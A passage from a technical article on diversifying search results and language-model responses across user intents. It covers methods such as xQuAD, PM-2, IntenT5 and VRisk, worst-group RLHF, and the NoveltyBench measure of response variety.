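xQuAD improved all three rankings when it used the official intents. When it used suggestions, it clearly improved only the weakest ranking, and suggestions from engine B made the other two worse. Related searches mostly worked less well than suggestions. They also matched more pages, so they may have been too broad to separate one intent from another.

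IA-Select did worse than no diversification, even though it was given the official intents. This is probably because it depends on V, which in this simulation came from ordinary scoring formulas that put pages in order but don't give reliable probabilities. If a formula gives a poor page a score near 1 for an intent, IA-Select gives that intent almost no weight when choosing later pages. xQuAD can also rely on relevance to the original query, and with BM25 and DPH it worked best at a λ of about 0.15, which leaves most of the weight on ordinary relevance.

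The Mercury example, where the chances are exact, gives the opposite result. With expected relevance as P(d | q), xQuAD at λ = 0.15 picks {A, B, E}, the same set as the probability ranking principle, and picks {A, C, D} only when λ is above 0.89. The two values of λ aren't directly comparable, because the formulas' scores are on different scales. Still, the relevance term protects against bad estimates but becomes an obstacle when the estimates are good.

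Santos and colleagues also compared equal weights for the specific queries with two kinds of estimated weights, and equal weights worked better for BM25 and DPH. This is weak evidence against using intent shares. The estimates were based on how many pages matched each query and how well those pages ranked, which reflects what people publish more than what they search for. Also, α-nDCG counts every intent equally, so using the true shares wouldn't have improved a system's score.

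### PM-2 and proportional places

IA-Select and xQuAD lose interest in an intent once it has a good result. Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, aim instead for a list whose make-up matches the popularity of the intents. They adapt the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses to allot seats in parliament. Each place in the list goes to the intent with the largest quotient

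$$\frac{v_i}{2s_i+1}$$

where vᵢ is the intent's popularity and sᵢ is the number of places it already has. In the Mercury example, the quotients start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The planet takes the first place and falls to 0.5/3 = 0.17, so the metal takes the second and the god the third.

A page can serve several intents, so the full method, *PM-2*, adds two rules. When it fills a place for one intent, it also gives a page some credit for serving the other intents, and a parameter λ sets how much. It then divides the place among the intents according to how relevant the page is to each. For any λ above about 0.57, PM-2 picks A, C and D.

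The two approaches differ more when one intent dominates. Dang and Croft give the example of the query "java", where 90% of users want the programming language and 10% want the island. They consider the best list of ten to be nine results about the language and one about the island. In a list of three, the language's quotients are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.18, all larger than the island's 0.1, so the language gets all three places. Under the at-least-one objective, if each page satisfies 90% of the users who want its subject, the island gets second place, because the first page leaves only 9% of users still looking for the language, fewer than the 10% who want the island.

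Agrawal and colleagues reject allotting results in proportion to each intent's popularity, because this can give a popular intent more results than its users need. If 60% of people who type "Flash" want the Adobe Flash player, six of ten results would be about it, although the official site alone would satisfy most of them.

Users who need several good results are better off with proportional allotment. Suppose there are ten places to fill and plenty of independent Mercury responses as good as A, C and D. Proportional allotment gives five places to the planet, three to the metal and two to the god, while the at-least-one objective gives them three, four and three. Both sets satisfy about 99% of users at least once, but a planet user gets 4.5 satisfying responses on average from the proportional set and 2.7 from the at-least-one set. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants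 opinions on a product needs more than one result, and that their objective would have to change for such users.

In Dang and Croft's tests with suggested queries, PM-2 scored higher than xQuAD on α-nDCG over the first 20 results, with 0.320 against 0.300 on the TREC 2009 queries and 0.437 against 0.358 on the 2010 queries. Only the 2010 difference was statistically significant. Dang and Croft had no intent shares and treated all intents as equally popular, so the tests compared two ways of spreading places over equally weighted intents and provide little evidence about proportionality to intent shares.

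PM-2 also depends heavily on its pool. It reserves a place for an intent even if no page in the pool serves that intent, and fills the place with an irrelevant page that scores well. When the top 50 pages covered less than half of a query's intents, PM-2 lowered the scores of more queries than it raised. This problem affected xQuAD less.

A short list can't match strict proportions, because an island page can't fill three tenths of a place. A later method by Sarwar, Addanki and Montazeralghaem maximises relevance while keeping the proportions only on average across many lists. In one setting, it scored 5.5% higher than PM-2 on α-nDCG. For "java" with three places, this could mean including an island page in 30% of the lists.

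### IntenT5 and intents from a language model

Suggested queries come from the logs of large search engines, which few researchers can access. In *IntenT5*, MacAvaney, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) generated the specific queries with a language model instead. They trained T5, a small model by today's standards, on 10.4 million Bing queries so that it learned to continue a query as users would. Given "penguins", it proposes words such as "habitat". A scoring model then rates each page against each extended query, and xQuAD or PM-2 combines the ratings.

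The table shows α-nDCG over the first 20 results PM-2 selected for 300 TREC queries from 2009 to 2014. DPH is a word-based formula, and the other three scoring models are neural networks.

| Scoring model | No diversification | IntenT5 | Google suggestions | Official intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPH | 0.397 | 0.421 | 0.423 | 0.457 |
| BERT | 0.379 | 0.436 | 0.411 | 0.421 |
| monoT5 | 0.427 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.472 |
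| ColBERT | 0.427 | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.455 |

IntenT5 improved all four rankings significantly, but the gain with BERT was more than twice the gain with DPH or monoT5. With BERT and ColBERT, the generated intents beat the official ones that the scoring used. Missing judgments may explain part of this, because the scoring gives no credit for a page that nobody has judged. TREC's assessors worked before such models existed. For these two rankings, they had judged only about half of the top 20 pages when the official intents were used, compared with about 60% with IntenT5.

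The gains came mainly from faceted queries. On the 62 ambiguous ones, IntenT5 produced a significant improvement in only one of eight combinations of scoring model and selection method. Official intents produced none, so the small number of queries may be part of the reason, but IntenT5 also missed meanings. Its top 20 continuations of "penguins" were all very general or about the animal, and none concerned the Pittsburgh ice hockey team. It also proposed "football" and "tuition" for a nonexistent school, Wendleton College.

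These errors are weak evidence about current models, which have far more knowledge than T5. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) already uses a model to name the interpretations of a request, although that model also writes the answers instead of selecting them from a pool. The structure of IntenT5 is still useful because a model lists the intents and a separate, fixed rule chooses the items, so a developer can check the list before it affects what users see.

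### Choosing k of N sampled responses

The same procedure works for a language model's responses. A developer samples N responses, lists the intents with their shares, estimates how well each response serves each intent, and runs IA-Select to choose k. The guarantee still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the items are web pages.

For small sets, the developer doesn't need the guarantee. There are only 161,700 ways to choose 3 responses from 100, and a computer can score all of them almost instantly. This exhaustive search also avoids the error that the greedy method made when the three meanings of Mercury had equal shares. It selects {A, C, D} with both the equal shares and the true ones. The greedy method is valuable for larger sets, such as 10 responses from 100, where there are about 17 trillion possibilities.

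Selecting from a larger pool is much better than showing the first few samples. If a model writes about the three meanings of Mercury in proportion to their intent shares, a pool of ten responses contains all three meanings 86% of the time, compared with 18% for a pool of three. When the pool contains all three, the selection step can pick one response for each meaning.

The estimates are harder to get than the guarantee. Intent shares could come from conversation logs, but a new product has none, and a language model's estimate of what people want may reflect which topics are most common in its training data. Counting how often each intent appears among the samples would be worse. Dang and Croft define an intent's popularity as its share of the retrieved documents. If we applied that definition to a model that writes about the planet 90% of the time, PM-2 would give the planet nine places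 out of ten, although only half the users want it.

A per-intent quality score requires a judge, either a person or another model, to rate every response for every intent. With 100 responses and three intents, the judge must give 300 ratings, all of them realistic probabilities. Suppose a lenient judge estimates that the overview E satisfies 80% of the users with each meaning, when it actually satisfies 40%. Then even an exhaustive search picks {E, A, C}, which appears to satisfy 93.8% of users but really satisfies 81.4%, less than {A, C, D}. Larger pools increase this risk because they contain more responses that a judge might overrate.

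The independence assumption is also less likely to hold for samples than for web pages. Different people write the pages about a subject, so a reader who finds one too technical may well like another. Samples from one model tend to be alike, so if the first account of the planet is too technical for someone, the second probably will be too. Treating "planet, for beginners" and "planet, in technical detail" as separate intents would reduce the problem, but it would require more ratings and more shares to estimate.

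A selection rule can only choose from the responses the model wrote. If a model writes about the god in 2% of its responses, a pool of ten has no response about the god 82% of the time, and a pool of 100 has none 13% of the time. At 0.1%, even a pool of 100 has none 90% of the time. IA-Select does let a developer see this gap. If the god's weight is still 0.2 after its picks, a fifth of the users want the god and have no response that satisfies them, and the developer can ask the model directly for a response about the god.

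## VRisk, which scores the worst-served users

IA-Select, which chooses results intent by intent, leaves out the god whenever a second account of the planet would satisfy more people. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' aim of minimising the risk of dissatisfaction for the "average user". Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) object that average satisfaction can be high even when people with rarer intents get nothing they want. They also point out that users tend to remember failed searches more than the many successful ones. They propose VRisk, a *tail measure* that scores how well a list serves the worst-served fraction of users.

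### Why averaging over intents may not reward diversity

Many measures score a list for one intent by adding up the relevance of its results, each multiplied by a fixed weight for its rank. Let w_i be the weight of rank i, rel(d_i, c) the relevance of the result at that rank to intent c, and p_c the intent's share. Averaging the score over intents gives

$$\sum_c p_c\,V(R\mid c)=\sum_c p_c\sum_i w_i\,\text{rel}(d_i,c)$$

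$$=\sum_i w_i\sum_c p_c\,\text{rel}(d_i,c)$$

The second line only changes the order of the sums. Its inner sum is the expected relevance of one result, which is the last column of the original Mercury table. The best list is therefore sorted by expected relevance, in line with the probability ranking principle, and knowing the intents doesn't change it. This applies to average relevance and to nDCG before its final division.

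With the division, nDCG behaves almost the same way. Takehi and colleagues use an example with two intents, with shares of 51% and 49%. Suppose a list has two places, each result serves one intent, and there are plenty of results for both. The rank discounts are 1 and 0.631, which total 1.631. A list that serves only the majority scores 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, for a weighted average of 0.510. A list with a majority result first and a minority result second scores 0.613 for the majority and 0.387 for the minority, for a weighted average of 0.502. The first list scores higher even though it gives 49% of users nothing.

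This depends on how many good pages exist for each intent. If only one page in the collection serves the minority, the ideal total for that intent falls to 1, and the mixed list scores 0.622. So intent-weighted nDCG can reward diversity, but only when good pages for an intent are scarce. Agrawal and colleagues used this measure to compare IA-Select with commercial search engines, so IA-Select's small lead is weak evidence that it covered more intents.

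Takehi and colleagues' criticism doesn't hold for α-nDCG, although they extend it to that metric. At α = 0.5, the second result for the majority gets half as much credit as the first, so the one-sided list totals 1.315 and the mixed list 1.631. Dividing by the ideal total gives scores of 0.81 and 1.00. Weighting the gains by intent share doesn't change the order. The preference for the mixed list disappears only at α = 0, where repeats get full credit.

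ERR-IA and the at-least-one objective also reward the mixed list, because they discount repeats too. Takehi and colleagues found that methods that average over intents were fairly robust when combined with ERR, and they suggest ERR to anyone who has to use such a method. The linearity argument is correct, but it applies only to measures that add up relevance, and several established measures don't. A narrower objection applies to all of them, because they can still trade a rare intent for a common one if that raises the total.

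### Measuring the tail

VRisk starts with a target T_c for each intent, which by default is the best score that any list could achieve for that intent. The loss for users with intent c is the amount by which a list R falls short:

$$\ell_c(R)=\max\bigl(0,\;T_c-V(R\mid c)\bigr)$$

To calculate VRisk, sort the intents from the largest loss to the smallest, go down the list until their shares add up to β, and average the losses over those users. If the last intent's share goes beyond β, only part of it counts. The same number comes from the formula

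$$\text{VRisk}_\beta(R)=\min_{\zeta}\Bigl[\zeta+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_c p_c\max\bigl(0,\;\ell_c(R)-\zeta\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the best ζ is the loss at the edge of the tail. Finance uses this quantity under the name *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. At β = 1 it is the average loss over everyone, and when β is no larger than the smallest share it is the loss of the worst-served intent.

The Mercury example shows the effect with room for only two responses. The table sets the target at 1 for every intent, so the loss is the chance that a user leaves unsatisfied. It again treats the chances as independent.

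| Set | Planet (0.5) | Metal (0.3) | God (0.2) | Users satisfied | VRisk, β = 0.2 | VRisk, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 69.0% | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| A, E | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67.0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 61.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| C, E | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 54.4% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

{A, C} satisfies the most users but nobody who wants the god. {A, E}, which contains the brief overview, satisfies two percentage points fewer and gives every intent at least a 40% chance of being satisfied, though the chance for people who want the metal falls from 80% to 40%. VRisk ranks {A, E} above {A, C} when β is below 0.4 and below it when β is higher. {C, E} has the same VRisk as {A, E} in both columns, although it satisfies far fewer people, so ties on a tail measure have to be broken with the average.

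Showing more responses can remove this conflict. With one response, A satisfies the most people (45%), but only the overview gives every group a chance. With three, {A, C, D} is best by both standards. It satisfies 85% of users, and every intent has at least an 80% chance.

VRisk applies to intents, though, not to individual people. A loss of 0.1 for the planet intent means that one in ten users who mean the planet gets nothing useful, but VRisk assigns all ten a loss of 0.1. If the responses always fail a few of these users for the same reason, such as a need for a simpler explanation, those users show up in the tail only once someone lists them as a separate intent.

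### VRisker and its guarantee

*VRisker* is a greedy method for finding a list with low VRisk. It fills one place at a time with the item that lowers VRisk most, and breaks ties by choosing the item with the highest average score.

Takehi and colleagues state that VRisker achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in VRisk for measures that add up relevance. This is false for small β. Suppose four intents have shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Item X serves intents 1 and 2, Y serves 1 and 3, and Z serves 2 and 4. There are two places to fill, β is 0.2, and each intent's target is one relevant item. Any single item leaves at least 40% of users with nothing, so no first pick lowers VRisk, and the tie-break selects X. Adding Y leaves out intent 4 and adding Z leaves out intent 3, so either way 20% of users still have nothing and VRisk stays at its maximum. Y and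 Z together would have served everyone, so VRisker achieves none of the possible reduction.

While ζ stays fixed, extra items bring diminishing returns, so the usual argument for greedy choice works. But the best set may have a different ζ from the greedy set. The proof mistakenly assumes that the improvement available at the greedy set's ζ is at least as large as the true improvement, when it is at most as large.

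No other fast method can offer such a guarantee for every β, unless P = NP. When all targets are equal and β is no larger than the smallest share, VRisk drops below its maximum only if the set serves every intent. A method guaranteed to achieve even 1% of the possible reduction would have to find such a set whenever one exists, and finding one is NP-hard. The same reasoning rules out a weaker guarantee that Takehi and colleagues give for nDCG. The 63% guarantee holds at β = 1, where VRisk is an ordinary average.

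This fits earlier results about CVaR. Maehara showed in 2015 that the CVaR of a submodular objective need not be submodular, and *An Exact Method for Constrained Maximization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) reports that this holds for every risk level strictly between 0 and 1. According to *An Approximation Algorithm for Risk-averse Submodular Optimization* (2018), Maehara also ruled out any fast algorithm that guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. Researchers then turned to the easier problem, described in *Online Risk-Averse Submodular Maximization* (2021), of choosing a probability distribution over sets instead of a single set. Methods for that problem do have guarantees.

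The greedy method can also fail on the Mercury example. With three places and β = 0.2, it picks the overview first, because no other single response lowers VRisk. It then adds A and C through tie-breaks and ends with a VRisk of 0.6, whereas {A, C, D} has a VRisk of 0.2. A developer choosing a small set can avoid this by checking every possible set. VRisk needs the same inputs as IA-Select.

### Tests on search results and films

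Takehi and colleagues tested VRisker on three datasets. NTCIR INTENT-2 has 95 Japanese queries with estimated intent shares, and TREC Web 2012 has 50 queries whose intents they treated as equally common. Both average about six intents per query. For the third, a set of film ratings called MovieLens, they treated each of 42,902 users as a query and each genre as an intent, with shares based on the genres in the user's history. They took relevance from existing judgments and ratings, so the tests compare the selection rules under favourable conditions.

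The main experiments used lists of ten with β = 0.1 and compared VRisker with a ranking by expected relevance. Across six ways of scoring a list, VRisker lowered VRisk by about 20% to 40% and the average score by about 0% to 10%. The most favourable result came from lists of 25 on the NTCIR queries, where VRisk fell by 33% and the average score by only 2%. The 33% is a reduction in the size of the loss for the worst-served users, so it doesn't mean that a third fewer users failed to find anything.

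β controlled the trade-off as intended. At β = 0.05, VRisker cut the tail loss by 20% to 30% for 3% to 5% of the average score. At β = 0.8 it cut the loss by only 2% to 3%, at almost no cost. However, small changes in β have no effect on some queries. If six intents are equally common, each has a share of about 17%, and every β below that scores only the single worst-served intent.

VRisker also did better than IA-Select, xQuAD and maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which were mostly no better for the tail than the baseline. This is weaker evidence against IA-Select than it seems, because most of the tests scored each intent by average relevance, so a user who found one perfect page among ten counted as having a large loss. IA-Select stops adding pages on an intent once one has probably satisfied the user. That is the right behaviour for someone who needs a single explanation of Mercury, but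 average relevance penalises it.

Despite the failed guarantee, VRisker came close to the best possible VRisk, which Takehi and colleagues calculated with an exact solver. It also kept the lowest VRisk when they added random noise to the intent shares to simulate estimation errors, and at the highest noise level it had the best average score too. They suggest that VRisker serves the main intents even when their estimated shares are too low.

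The choice of target matters more for language models than it did in these tests. Lowering the target to 20% of the best achievable score brought VRisk to zero on all three datasets, so every intent got at least that much. But the best achievable score depends on the pool. If all of a model's sampled responses are about the planet, the best achievable score for the god is zero, so users who want the god have no loss and VRisk can look perfect. A fixed target avoids this problem, but with a target of 1 and β = 0.2, every set from that pool gets the worst possible VRisk, so a good account of the planet scores the same as a bad one.

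### Training models for the worst-off group

Averages cause the same problem in training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single reward model learns the different preferences of two groups, which they simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, it predicted 70.4% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

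Chakraborty and colleagues instead learn a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to maximise the lowest group's expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_u(y)\bigr]$$

Here π is the language model, y is a response, and r_u is the reward for group u. The full objective also has a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The objective resembles VRisk with a very small β and equal targets. The groups don't need labels, because the method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. But someone has to choose the number of groups in advance.

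In one test, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 60.0% judged by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on equal numbers from both groups won 56.0% and 52.0%. With a ten-to-one mix, it won 55.1% and 45.1%. The equal mix is the fairer comparison, because the separate reward models also learned from one. These are small tests with simulated people, but improving results for one group didn't worsen them for the other.

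*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea without a reward model, by minimising the training loss of the group with the highest loss. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that under this method, a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the best it could have had. They compare each group with its own best option, much as VRisk's default target does. A group's *distortion* is the average satisfaction its members would get from the best fixed mix of responses for that group, divided by the average satisfaction they actually get. A distortion of 1 means the group is as satisfied as it would be with that mix.

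Their method gives a guarantee to every group named in advance, even when groups overlap. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned a single policy for everyone and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. The single policy gave higher average satisfaction than random serving but left several groups less satisfied, the pattern Takehi and colleagues criticise in search.

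Brodkey and colleagues' method needs to know which groups each user belongs to when it serves a response. This is realistic for stable preferences that a user's account records, such as a liking for short answers. The method helps less with "Tell me about Mercury", where the account may not show whether the user means the planet or the metal. A response set doesn't require that knowledge, because users can pick the response they want.

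Some training methods apply CVaR to the worst responses instead of the worst-served users. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse training that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses sampled for a prompt. This makes bad responses rarer but doesn't help users whose preferences the reward leaves out. If the reward favours the planet, a model that always writes an excellent account of the planet has no bad responses, but it fails half of the users who ask about Mercury.

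### Who sets β, and who is on the list

The mathematics does not determine β. In the Mercury example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the choice from {A, E} to {A, C}, which decides whether users who want the god get anything. Takehi and colleagues leave both β and the target to whoever runs the system. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether a model should follow the average person, experts or a democratic majority, or put basic rights or the most vulnerable people first, and treats the answer as a matter of justified governance. Choosing β is a small version of that decision. A company that optimises the average has also chosen β = 1, even if nobody discussed it.

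A low β is easier to defend for some requests than for others. If a rare reading of a medical question concerns an emergency, leaving it out could do serious harm, but someone who wanted the Roman god can ask again. VRisk treats the two cases alike unless the designer gives the intents different targets or weights.

A low β also gives whoever writes the list of intents more influence over the result. Suppose the Mercury list also included outboard motors, with a 2% share. At β = 0.02, every set without Response F would have the worst possible VRisk, so the chosen set would have to include F. At β = 0.2, {A, C, D} would still score 0.28, because the 2% make up only a tenth of the tail. Shares as small as 2% are also the hardest to estimate, so a very small β makes the result depend on the least reliable numbers.

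Intents missing from the list don't count in the average or the tail. A developer could reserve a share for unlisted intents and assume that no response serves them. If that share is 10% and β is 0.1, users with unlisted intents fill the whole tail and every set gets the same VRisk. With β = 0.2, they fill half the tail, so VRisk still depends on how well each set serves the listed intents. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee also covers only groups named in advance. They suggest adding a group that contains everyone, which protects the overall average but not any particular unnamed group.

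## NoveltyBench and a search measure applied to model responses

VRisk and IA-Select need a list of intents, which nobody can complete for an open-ended request such as "Tell me a riddle". Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) introduced *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark that needs no such list. It draws ten responses to each request, groups similar responses, and scores the result with a model of user behaviour from web search. The researchers also reviewed 67 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that over 90% judged only one response per request, which doesn't show how varied a model's responses are.

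### A user who keeps asking

The user model comes from *rank-biased precision*, a search measure that Moffat and Zobel proposed in 2008. It assumes that a user reads the first result and then, after each result, continues to the next with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. The user therefore reaches result i with probability p^(i−1). If rel_i is the relevance of result i, from 0 to 1, the measure is

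$$\text{RBP}=(1-p)\sum_{i}p^{\,i-1}\,\text{rel}_i$$

Such a user reads 1/(1 − p) results on average, so the factor in front converts the expected total into relevance per result read.

Zhang and colleagues call p the user's *patience* and set it to 0.8. With a language model, continuing means requesting another response. About half of users get as far as a fourth response, and 13% reach a tenth. The score for k responses is

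$$\text{utility}_k=\frac{\text{new}_1u_1+p\,\text{new}_2u_2+\dots+p^{k-1}\,\text{new}_ku_k}{1+p+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here u_i is the quality of response i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the response differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. The denominator is the sum of the weights, so ten perfect responses that all differ score 10. At p = 0 only the first response counts, as in most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also report *distinct_k*, the number of different groups among the k responses. This count ignores quality and order.

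In this model, a user's chance of continuing doesn't depend on what they have read. Someone who has just found the perfect riddle is as likely to request another as someone who hasn't. Under ERR-IA, by contrast, satisfied users stop. NoveltyBench's assumption suits a person collecting ideas better than one who needs a single good answer.

### When two responses count as the same

Zhang and colleagues call two responses *functionally equivalent* unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. Responses that differ only in style, tone or length are usually equivalent too.

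The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100. The figure is 71% in an appendix, but only 79% fits the F1 score (another measure of accuracy), which is 0.811 in both places. To form the groups, a program compares each new response with one random member of each existing group. The response joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

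Classifier errors can distort the count considerably. Suppose the classifier judges a fifth of equivalent pairs to be different and a fifth of different pairs to be equivalent, and its errors are independent. Ten versions of the same answer would then form two groups on average, and ten different answers would form only about 5.5, because an answer starts a new group only if the classifier judges it different from every existing group. Some models score above 5.5, so the real errors must distort the count less than this. Even so, the count probably understates the variety of very diverse sets.

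The definition also doesn't specify which user it refers to. In the Mercury example, a user who has read Response A, about the planet, benefits from Response C only if they wanted the metal. A user who wanted two sentences about the planet would benefit from a shorter version of A, but the labelling rule would probably treat the two versions as equivalent. The count therefore misses many differences in preference.

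### Requests and results

Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 requests themselves. These ask for something random (a roll of an imaginary 20-sided die), one of many possible facts (a capital city in Africa), creative writing (a riddle) or an opinion (the best car to get in 2023). The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the requests that allow several good answers, and its choices matched human labels for 85 of 100 requests.

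GPT-4o's instructions also required a single, clear request, such as "Recommend a reliable espresso machine" rather than just "espresso machine". "Tell me about Mercury" might well fail this test too, so NoveltyBench mainly covers open-ended requests rather than ambiguous ones.

The researchers sampled ten independent responses to each request from each of 20 models at temperature 1. A reward model rated the quality of each response. The table shows eight of the 20 models.

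| Model | Distinct responses in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

These counts are one lower than those on the NoveltyBench leaderboard, which appears to count one group too many. The leaderboard gives 3.65 for GPT-4o mini, for example. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a version of the test in a public collection of evaluations, lists 2.65 as the paper's figure and reports 2.62 from its own run in December 2025.

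With this correction, 12 of the 20 models averaged fewer than three distinct responses in ten, including every model from Anthropic and OpenAI and every Gemini model. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses that Zhang and colleagues print, whereas eight people named eight different cars. Its five rolls of the die all fell between 13 and 17. Repetition is clearly wrong for the die, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be desirable for the car, because one person would also give the same answer each time.

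Larger models often gave less varied responses than smaller ones in the same family. Gemma 2 gave 5.66 distinct responses with 2 billion parameters, but only 3.03 with 27 billion. GPT-4o was an exception, with slightly more varied responses than GPT-4o mini. Among the Gemma and Llama models, the larger ones did better when only the first response counted, but their utility fell faster as patience increased.

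Variety alone didn't guarantee a high utility score. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied responses of the 20 models, but many of them were poor. The Gemma 2 models had three of the four highest utility scores, but the reward model was built from Gemma 2 27B, so it may favour that family's style.

### Newer models

These models are now old, but the newer ones with published scores are about as repetitive. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.71 distinct responses in ten for Nemotron 3 Super, 3.23 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 2.93 for Qwen 3.5 35B. Their utility scores ranged from 3.19 to 3.43, close to GPT-4o's 3.27. A diffusion model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, had only 2.47 distinct responses and a utility of 2.89. None of these was among the strongest models of 2026.

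In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) found similar repetition in stronger models. They asked 55 models for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, a standard creativity test for people. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar". Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 lists, even at temperature 2. Each list was varied but resembled the model's other lists, so a model can be good at covering many possibilities in one response and still give nearly the same response every time.

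Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute to this. Across five models, Schapiro and colleagues counted an average of 296 different words in 40 lists before this training and 97 afterwards, although the average test score rose.

Whether more capable models are generally more repetitive is less certain. NoveltyBench utility correlated at −0.32 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but with only about two dozen models, this could be due to chance. On Hivemind, another test of how much repeated responses differ, the correlation was −0.59. Responses also express a narrow range of values. Community Alignment studies this problem and samples responses for people with different values.

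Even a varied model may produce its responses in the wrong proportions. Abaskohi and colleagues gave models 448 problems with known probability distributions, such as drawing a random number or shuffling a short list. They sampled 100 answers to each problem and used a statistical test to check whether the answers differed detectably from random draws. An ordinary random number generator passed on every problem. The best model passed on 33% of them, GPT-5.4 on 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, and the last two failed every shuffling problem.

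These results suggest that we can't rely on a model to write about the planet, the metal and the god in proportion to how many people want each. Models often miss the proportions even when the prompt includes them, and "Tell me about Mercury" doesn't include any.

### Asking for a different answer

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to get more variety from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, using eight responses to each of the 100 requests they had written. Rewording the request each time helped only a little, as did a general instruction to give unique answers. The third method kept all earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. This made all three models' answers about as varied as those eight of the paper's authors gave to the same requests, and the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility than the authors' answers.

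The authors all worked or studied at one institution, so their answers probably vary less than those of people in general. But the result shows that the models could produce many more answers than independent sampling revealed. The method's main drawback is that the model has to finish each response before starting the next.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) get more variety from independent samples by instructing the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose its answer, for example by adding up the characters' numeric codes. For DeepSeek-R1 on the WildChat requests, this raised the number of distinct responses among eight from 3.39 to 5.25, and utility from 4.08 to 4.86.

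On the other 100 requests, the random string raised the number of distinct responses from 4.70 to 6.19. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gave fewer distinct responses (5.57) but slightly higher utility (6.03 against 5.92). The method that produces the largest number of distinct responses therefore doesn't always have the highest utility.

### Compared with α-nDCG

α-nDCG is a measure that discounts repetition, and at α = 1 it gives no credit for repeats, just as utility does. Utility discounts responses for rank less than α-nDCG does up to the fifth response, and more from the sixth on. The tenth response has 0.13 times the weight of the first under utility and 0.29 times under α-nDCG.

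Utility also avoids two of α-nDCG's problems with generated responses. Utility is divided by a fixed maximum, so a set's score doesn't change when another model adds a response to the pool. It counts each response once, however many meanings the response mentions. Three equivalent overviews of Mercury could score perfectly under α-nDCG, but only the first would add to the score under utility.

Giving every Mercury response a quality of 8 shows the main weakness. The weights for three responses are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and we divide by their total, 2.44. In {A, B, C}, B repeats A and adds nothing, so the score is 8 × (1 + 0.64) / 2.44, or about 5.4. The last column assumes that B satisfies exactly the same users as A.

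| Set | Utility | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C: the planet twice, then the metal | 5.4 | 69% |
| A, C, D: the planet, the metal, the god | 8.0 | 85% |
| A, C, F: the planet, the metal, outboard motors | 8.0 | 69% |

The measure penalises B for repeating A but gives F full credit, although neither B nor F satisfies anyone new. The formula has no term for how many people want a response. It also adds up the quality of A, C and D as if one person benefited from all three, when each Mercury user wants only one. The sum makes more sense for someone who wants several responses, such as a person collecting riddles.

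Only the quality rating could penalise F. A reward model might rate F lower because an account of outboard motors is an unusual answer, but it might then also rate D lower, which a fifth of users want. One reward model represents all users here, and Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment showed that such a model can predict a small group's choices worse than guessing.

The choice of reward model also affects the scores. Inspect Evals used a smaller one and measured a utility of 3.55 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 3.11 in the original test. That difference of 0.44 is larger than the 0.16 gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, so utility scores are comparable only when they use the same reward model.

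### Coverage of human responses

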